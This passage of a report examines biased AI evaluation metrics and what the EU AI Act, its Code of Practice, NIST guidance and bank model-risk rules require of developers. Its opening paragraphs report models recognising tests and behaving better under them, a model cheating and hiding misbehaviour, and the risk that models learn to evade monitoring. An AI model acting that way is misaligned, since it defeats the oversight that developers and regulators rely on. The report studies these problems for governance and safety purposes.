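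Opus 4.6 misbehaved more with the pattern suppressed than Opus 4.5 did in ordinary tests. But the comparison is unfair because Opus 4.5 may also have recognised the tests. To find out whether the bias changes the ranking, Anthropic would have to suppress the pattern in both models and run the same version of the tests. Anthropic still used the ordinary scores, but warned that Opus 4.6 might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. It said that none of the problems it had found affected its decision to deploy the model. Anthropic published less than this about the effect for Mythos 5.2, as cheema complained.

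OpenAI uses a method that gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. In a deployment simulation, researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and let the new model answer instead. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Because the situations are real, this rate should be closer to what users will experience than a rate from artificial tests. However, the simulation covers only what people asked the earlier model to do, and they may ask a more capable model to do riskier things.

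Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor substitute for these methods. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or recognised them without saying so. METR, which could read the model's full reasoning, reported substantial reasoning about the test environment.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported incidents. This gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low count of incidents is therefore reassuring only with separate evidence that the monitoring works, such as how many deliberately planted incidents it catches. METR says a traditional evaluation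 before release can't establish whether models are evading the monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Comparing the substitutes

The costs in this table are rough judgements, since neither company published them.

| Substitute | Likely bias | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Experts may see what they expect or hope to see, and their reasons are hard to check | Avoids the faults of automated tests, but often comes from the developer's own staff | Moderate, because experts need weeks of experience with the model |
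| Staff survey | Wording, few respondents, poor estimates of one's own productivity | Same as expert judgement | Low |
| Trend | Misses sudden leaps; old scores may contain the same error | Unaffected by the new model's behaviour, but contains no information about it | Low once the data exist |
| Other benchmarks | May share cheating, contamination or saturation | High if an outsider builds and runs them, low if the developer supplies the scores | Low to run, high to build |
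| Incident records | Include only what somebody notices and reports | High for public reports, low for internal ones | High, and most of the evidence arrives after release |

Using several substitutes helps only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a reassuring survey result and a reassuring expert judgement are each four times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds that the model is safe by 16. If the expert mainly talked to the employees who answered the survey, the combined factor may be little more than 4. Anthropic's survey, its officer's judgement and its examples of mistakes all came largely from its own staff using the same model.

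The best replacement for a saturated or compromised test is usually a harder one that somebody else keeps private. Before Mythos Preview's release, an outside partner gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to discover. Mythos Preview found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. Unlike the staff survey, this test clearly separated the two models. It was also biased in both directions, because a shortage of time held the model back, while the problem was unusually well suited to AI, with a clear goal and quick feedback.

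Such tests take a long time to build and may not stay difficult for long. A developer therefore has to start building the replacement while the old test still works, and run both on the same models before dropping the old one.

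## What do laws, standards and company policies require?

A developer that finds a metric biased mostly decides for itself what to do, though laws, standards and its own policies can limit that choice. Three questions help compare them: must the developer show that its metrics are valid, may it still use a metric that it knows is flawed, and who checks? Laws bind the developer, while standards are usually voluntary and a company can rewrite its own policies.

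### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks (RGPD, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

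These duties are binding, but the clause on evaluation does not mention validity or flawed metrics. A regulator could argue that a benchmark is no longer state of the art once an audit has found about 30% of its tasks broken, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro did. The word "standardised" is less helpful, because a flawed benchmark can still be in standard use. SWE-bench Verified was the closest thing AI coding had to a standard test, and its scores kept appearing in comparisons after OpenAI published its faults.

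### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

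Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and they promise that the evaluations in it will have three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning in the Code | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting | Large enough samples, no test data in training, inspection of outputs, blinded annotators |
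| External validity | Results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of the test environment, its variety and how it differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Independent replication, or giving the EU's AI Office the data and code |

For signatories, the answer to the first question is yes. The Code is weakest on external validity, because a developer could carefully record how its test differs from real use without checking whether the scores predict anything. In the study of medical advice, for example, describing the exam would not have revealed how little its scores predicted. The Code also doesn't ask developers to assess their audits, for instance with the six checks Li and colleagues propose. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published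 two months before the Code, collects practices that may promote the same three qualities, but these are only suggestions.

The Code covers systemic risks, not general product quality. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A sycophantic update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 would not clearly fall under any of them. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but its definition concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and a model that praises a bad business plan may not be doing so strategically. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, and the Code gives public mental health as an example, so a developer could include sycophancy there.

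### May a signatory use a flawed metric?

The Code restricts flawed metrics indirectly, since internal validity also means that evaluations are "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". A developer that knows its grader rejects correct answers would struggle to claim that the uncorrected score meets this standard, though it may still compute the score and look at it. The Code has no list of excluded metrics and no category for metrics that may only be monitored.

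Lighter checks during development need not meet the standard. Signatories run them at intervals they choose, such as after a certain amount of training, and use the results to decide whether to look more closely. A biased metric can therefore delay a closer look, but signatories must still do the full assessment before release.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for possible errors in the assessment, such as failing to draw out everything the model can do, and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. This resembles discounting a score, but the Code doesn't specify the margin's size.

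A margin helps only if somebody has estimated the size of the bias. Suppose again that the developer requires extra safeguards at a true score of 60% and uses the grader that rejects 15% of correct answers. A model that truly solves 60% of the tasks scores 51%, so the developer needs a margin of 9 points. If it picks a round 5 points and acts at 55%, it will miss models that truly solve between 60% and about 65% of the tasks.

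Much of the Code addresses scores that make a model look less capable than it is. Developers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. They must also give evaluators enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". This priority is right for hazard tests but helps less with honesty or refusal tests, where the dangerous error is a score that is too high. The general requirement of internal validity still applies to those tests.

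Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. After release, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation no longer holds, for example because of developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations". The update must be based on a full new assessment and completed within a "reasonable" time. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring developers to act on a known-biased metric. The duty does not apply if the metric made no material difference to the explanation, so a developer would need to run something like the removal test to know whether it applies.

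A few provisions also limit how biased metrics can re-enter decisions through training. Signatories may not train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' post-release tests without the evaluators' permission. When signatories describe their safeguards, they must state the limitations. The Code's example is training on bad behaviour in a way that makes future cases harder to spot. Penalising a model for admitting in its reasoning that it cheats has this problem. But the developer only has to report the problem, and none of these provisions stops it from using a biased metric to choose between versions of a model.

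### Where a benchmark score reduces scrutiny

One part of the Code gives benchmarks a decisive role. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a given risk. The signatory then doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk before release, and doesn't have to give them free access to study the model afterward. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report.

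To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Differential bias can let a more capable model meet this condition. Suppose the earlier model truly solves 60% of the tasks in a hazard test, and the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers, so it scores 54%. The new model solves 70%, but it writes its answers in an unfamiliar style, and the grader rejects 25% of the correct ones. It scores 52.5% and is treated as no more dangerous, although it solves 10 percentage points more of the tasks. Saturation can have a similar effect.

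The Code partly protects against this. The benchmarks must be state of the art, which should rule out saturated ones. The developer must allow a wide safety margin for measurement error, must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm, and must know of no difference between the models that would make the harm more likely. It must also justify the claim to the AI Office. But the exemption removes outside evaluators when the developer's own benchmarks look reassuring, and those evaluators would have had the best chance of discovering that the benchmarks were wrong.

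The earlier model may not have had much scrutiny either. Any model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the safe reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### Who checks, and who can overrule them?

Unless the exemption applies, signatories promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this outside evaluation if they search early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. They must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

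To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. How this applies to METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol is unclear. OpenAI did not control what METR concluded, but it could have blocked publication of some conclusions about risk, which comes close to control. The Code separately requires Model Reports to include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and to let the evaluators keep control over publication.

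These outsiders test the model. The Code doesn't ask them to test the developer's metrics, although a good evaluator may do so anyway.

Inside the company, the Code describes a division of labour that it presumes to be sufficient:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the management of systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates.
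- Another executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors that work.
- An audit function tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

Nobody on this list has explicit authority to rule out a metric, and the Code does not prevent executives from overruling an evaluator who objects to one. However, the Model Report must describe how they made the decision to proceed and whether outside evaluators informed it. Developers must also keep a record of key decisions in the risk assessment so that the AI Office can request it.

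The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim version. The developer does not have to wait for the office's approval before releasing the model. The report must contain at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 30% of a test's tasks are broken, five examples have an 83% chance of including at least one from a broken task, but the chance falls to about 23% if only 5% are broken. The office can ask for more examples, but it would also have to recognise the fault. In OpenAI's audits, that took several engineers per task.

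### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties became enforceable against model providers on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

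The EU AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, considers the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

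The Commission seems to be preparing to do that. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what providers say, though it gave no details. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

An evaluation by the AI Office would be a stronger check than a review of documents, because a developer's biased metric could not affect it. The office's own tests can also be biased, so it would need to audit them as carefully as it expects developers to audit theirs.

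### Company policies under the Code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the companies' own rules for managing severe risks. On their own, these policies are voluntary commitments. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so the company itself makes the final decision about disputed evidence.

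The European Commission's Code makes such promises easier to check. Each signatory must have a written framework that states which levels of capability call for which safeguards, and why. It must review the framework at least every 12 months and record any departures from it, with the reasons. It must also log how and why it changes the framework, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated version within five business days.

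A company can therefore still change an inconvenient threshold, but it can't do so quietly. Such a log is useful in cases like Anthropic's change between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The automated tests for the old threshold had stopped ruling anything out, which is a legitimate reason to rethink it, but a company in that position might also be tempted to choose an easier one.

The risk levels must also be measurable. For the four named risks, a signatory can't switch to another kind of criterion when measurement gets difficult. If it rules out its last usable metric for cyberattacks, for example, it has to find another. The Code accepts qualitative estimates of a risk's size, so an expert panel or staff survey might be enough, but it would have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's survey of 16 employees.

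### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI. The Princeton comment *NIST benchmark reliability* points out that NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework treats "Valid and Reliable" as the base for all other qualities of trustworthy AI. Beyond this principle, developers also need to know how to choose and run a test.

NIST's more specific document is AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it as an initial public draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The first two practices ask evaluators to define their objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. This is sensible and close to the first recommendation by Bean and colleagues. A developer that followed it would at least have to write down what it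 was using BBQ accuracy to measure.

The Princeton comment argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. This would catch models that succeed on one run and fail on the next, but it would not catch a biased metric.

Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, deals with random error, so its methods don't correct a biased score. It recommends a family of statistical models that, in many cases, measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and NIST illustrates them with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

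NIST is also starting to run its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. This should reduce contamination, though the answer keys for unseen data can still be faulty.

None of this settles whether a flawed metric may count in a release decision. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), a guide to running evaluations, explicitly leaves out how to interpret results and how evaluators should build their own tests. That limit is reasonable for a technical guide, but most of the mistakes described in this report happened at one of those two stages. A developer could therefore follow such a guide faithfully and still release a model based on a bad metric.

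### What bank supervisors used to ask for

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They price assets, approve loans and estimate losses with calculations that their supervisors call models. These models correspond to evaluation metrics, not to the AI models under test.

American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk management in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of the old text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued jointly.

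| Subject | Old guidance | New guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Described what supervisors expected | Sets no enforceable standards; ignoring it does not in itself lead to criticism by supervisors |
| Serious flaws | No use, or use under very tight constraints, until the bank fixes them | Banks generally consider adjusting or rebuilding the model |
| Validation | Generally by people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | By objective experts with sufficient independence; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
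| Review | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Inventory | Should list restrictions on use, inputs from other models and exceptions to policy | Should contain enough information to understand the risks |

The old guidance was more direct than the Code on all three questions. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or severely restrict its use, until it had fixed them. Control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use. They could grant temporary exceptions to the validation rules, but only with deadlines and limits on use. The inventory would have served much the same purpose as a register of what each metric may be used for.

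It also addressed launch pressure, noting that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. It therefore advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business that benefits. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to trust good user ratings over testers' unease fits that pattern.

Its warning about conservative adjustments also applies to safety margins. A margin that looks cautious may not be if the estimate behind it is wrong, and people can use it as an excuse not to fix the model. If the adjustments are excessive, users start to discount the results.

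The new guidance is looser. It still recommends validation and independent challenge, but it mentions limits on use only as an example of what a bank might do if it needs to use a model before validation is complete. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is too early to tell whether banks will now relax their controls.

AI developers could copy the old rules more easily than they could get the evidence those rules depend on. A bank can compare predicted losses with actual losses, often within days. A developer can't wait for an attack to find out whether its biological weapons test was accurate, so its validators would have to rely more on planted errors, fresh human labels and other indirect checks. It is therefore more important that the validators have no stake in the result, because later events are less likely to expose a mistake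 that suits them.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly. A bank that uses an AI judge to grade its chatbot must therefore work out its own controls for the judge.
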